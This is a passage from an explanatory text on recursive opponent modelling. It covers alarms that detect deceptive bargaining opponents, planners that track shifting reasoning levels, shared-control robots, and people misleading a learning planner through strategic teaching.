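The agent checks whether the opponent's actions look typical of a given type, and whether its own earnings are about what they should be against that type. If a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the game. For the first check in the bargaining game, the agent compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A repetitive sequence shrinks more than a random one, so a sender who keeps making the same low offer stands out.

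Once no types are left, the agent switches to a defensive policy. In the bargaining game, it rejects every remaining offer. In a second game, which is zero-sum, it plays maximin, the cautious plan the patrol planners used before they had data on poachers.

Rejecting every offer costs the receiver money too, but it works as a threat. The simulated level-2 sender could predict what would set off the alarm, so it varied its offers and made them more generous on average. The sender still pretended to be random but gained less from it, and with one setting the ratio of its earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

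False alarms also reduce the receiver's earnings here. A truly random sender can produce an unusual sequence by chance, and with strict settings the receiver often stopped dealing with such senders. Their offers average 0.5, so a receiver who rejects everything after the fourth round gives up about 4 units over the remaining eight rounds. No setting worked best against every type of sender.

When the alarm goes off, the agent learns that something is wrong with its list, but not what. The opponent may be thinking further ahead than the agent can model, or less far than it assumes. The agent may misunderstand the opponent's goals, or the opponent may be unusually generous. The agent still can't predict the opponent's next move, so it can't calculate a best response and needs a policy that doesn't depend on a prediction. An opponent who can simulate the alarm can also avoid triggering it by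 staying just within its limits. The alarm therefore reduces the harm from an opponent who thinks further ahead, but the agent remains at a disadvantage.

All the opponents were simulated, and the deceptive ones knew how the alarm worked. The alarm wouldn't deter people who didn't know about it. They would discover it only by setting it off, and the receiver would then reject everything they offered. A journal version by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), *ℵ-IPOMDP*, again tests the method in one bargaining-type game with partly shared interests and one with none.

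### When different levels lead to the same action

An agent can't learn someone's level from an action that every level would choose. After such an action, the planner that assumes a fixed level keeps its old estimate. The one that allows a 5% chance of change gradually loses confidence, because the person may have switched levels unnoticed. After ten such actions, the probability it assigns to level 1 falls from 98.3% to 67%. A planner that can follow changes therefore needs to keep seeing actions that help it tell the levels apart.

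Sometimes the difference between levels doesn't affect what a robot should do. At the narrow door, people at levels 0 and 2 both walk on, so a robot should stop for either. The difference would matter if the robot had already started through the door. A level-2 person expected the robot to wait and may stop on seeing that it hasn't, while a level-0 person pays no attention to the robot.

Holding an ingredient, as the *NestRL* agent does, is one way to get more informative actions from partners, since those with different abilities react differently. But such tests take time and can fail. When the first ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to a suitable one 61% of the time, and only 21% of those games succeeded. The shared-control robot doesn't run such tests. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost now and gives no value to what it might learn.

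### When the starting point moves

In a repeated guessing game, a planner might always assume that people start reasoning from 50. If their starting point falls between rounds, the planner can wrongly infer that they are thinking more steps ahead. Letting it revise its estimate of how many steps people think ahead would help it keep up, but its predictions would always be a round behind.

The shared-control robot has a version of this problem. All five of its candidates assume the person knows the task, has a fixed goal and controls the arm as if alone. If the person wants the arm somewhere else, or is still learning how it moves, all five may be wrong. The probabilities would not show this, because they depend only on the differences between the totals. With β at 1, totals of 1 and 2 give the first of two candidates a probability of 73%, and so do totals of 101 and 102, although both candidates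 predict far worse in the second case. The robot already computes the totals, so it could raise an alarm when all of them are high.

Alon and colleagues' alarm could detect such a change but would respond badly to it. It assumes that an opponent's type never changes, so the agent can't reconsider a type it has ruled out. A person who behaves like one type for six rounds and like another for the next six could therefore end up fitting neither, and the agent would treat the person's ordinary learning as a reason to stop cooperating.

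A designer can instead give the planner candidates that differ in starting point as well as level, but this makes them harder to tell apart. In the second round of Nagel's game, one step from the first-round average predicts a guess of 24.5 and two steps from 50 predict 22.2, a small difference given how much people's guesses vary. By the third round the predictions are 16.3 and 22.2, so the planner can tell the candidates apart if it waits.

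### When people respond to being modelled

People who notice that a planner is learning about them can exploit it through strategic teaching, which means choosing actions to mislead it. Suppose a person gains whenever the planner predicts the wrong level. After ten level-1 actions, the person can switch to level 2, and the fixed-level planner will predict wrongly for ten rounds before its estimate returns to even odds. The planner that allows for change returns to even odds after two rounds.

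But the person can then go back to level-1 actions, which the second planner no longer predicts. Someone who can keep track of the planner's estimate can always choose the action it rates less likely, so its prediction will be wrong in every round. The planner also revises its estimate by a fixed rule, which people can learn to exploit just as they learned the simpler rules in rock-paper-scissors.

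The shared-control robot faces a milder form of this problem, because the person wants to help. Each of its candidate models of the person, except the lowest, responds to one of the robots that the program calculated in advance. The real robot behaves differently from all of these because it combines its estimates into a new action each time. So none of the candidates represents a person who has got used to the real robot.

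The *NestRL* agent is better prepared, because its training partners reacted to what it did. It succeeded in 83% of the simple games when the partner committed first and 89% when it committed first itself, a difference that was not significant. But those partners had finished learning before they met the agent. They could respond to its choice of recipe, but couldn't work out how it makes that choice and change their approach, as a person might after months of working with it. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the impossibility of learning to cooperate with adaptive partner strategies in repeated games*, prove that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. A designer therefore has to choose which kinds of adaptation to prepare the agent for.
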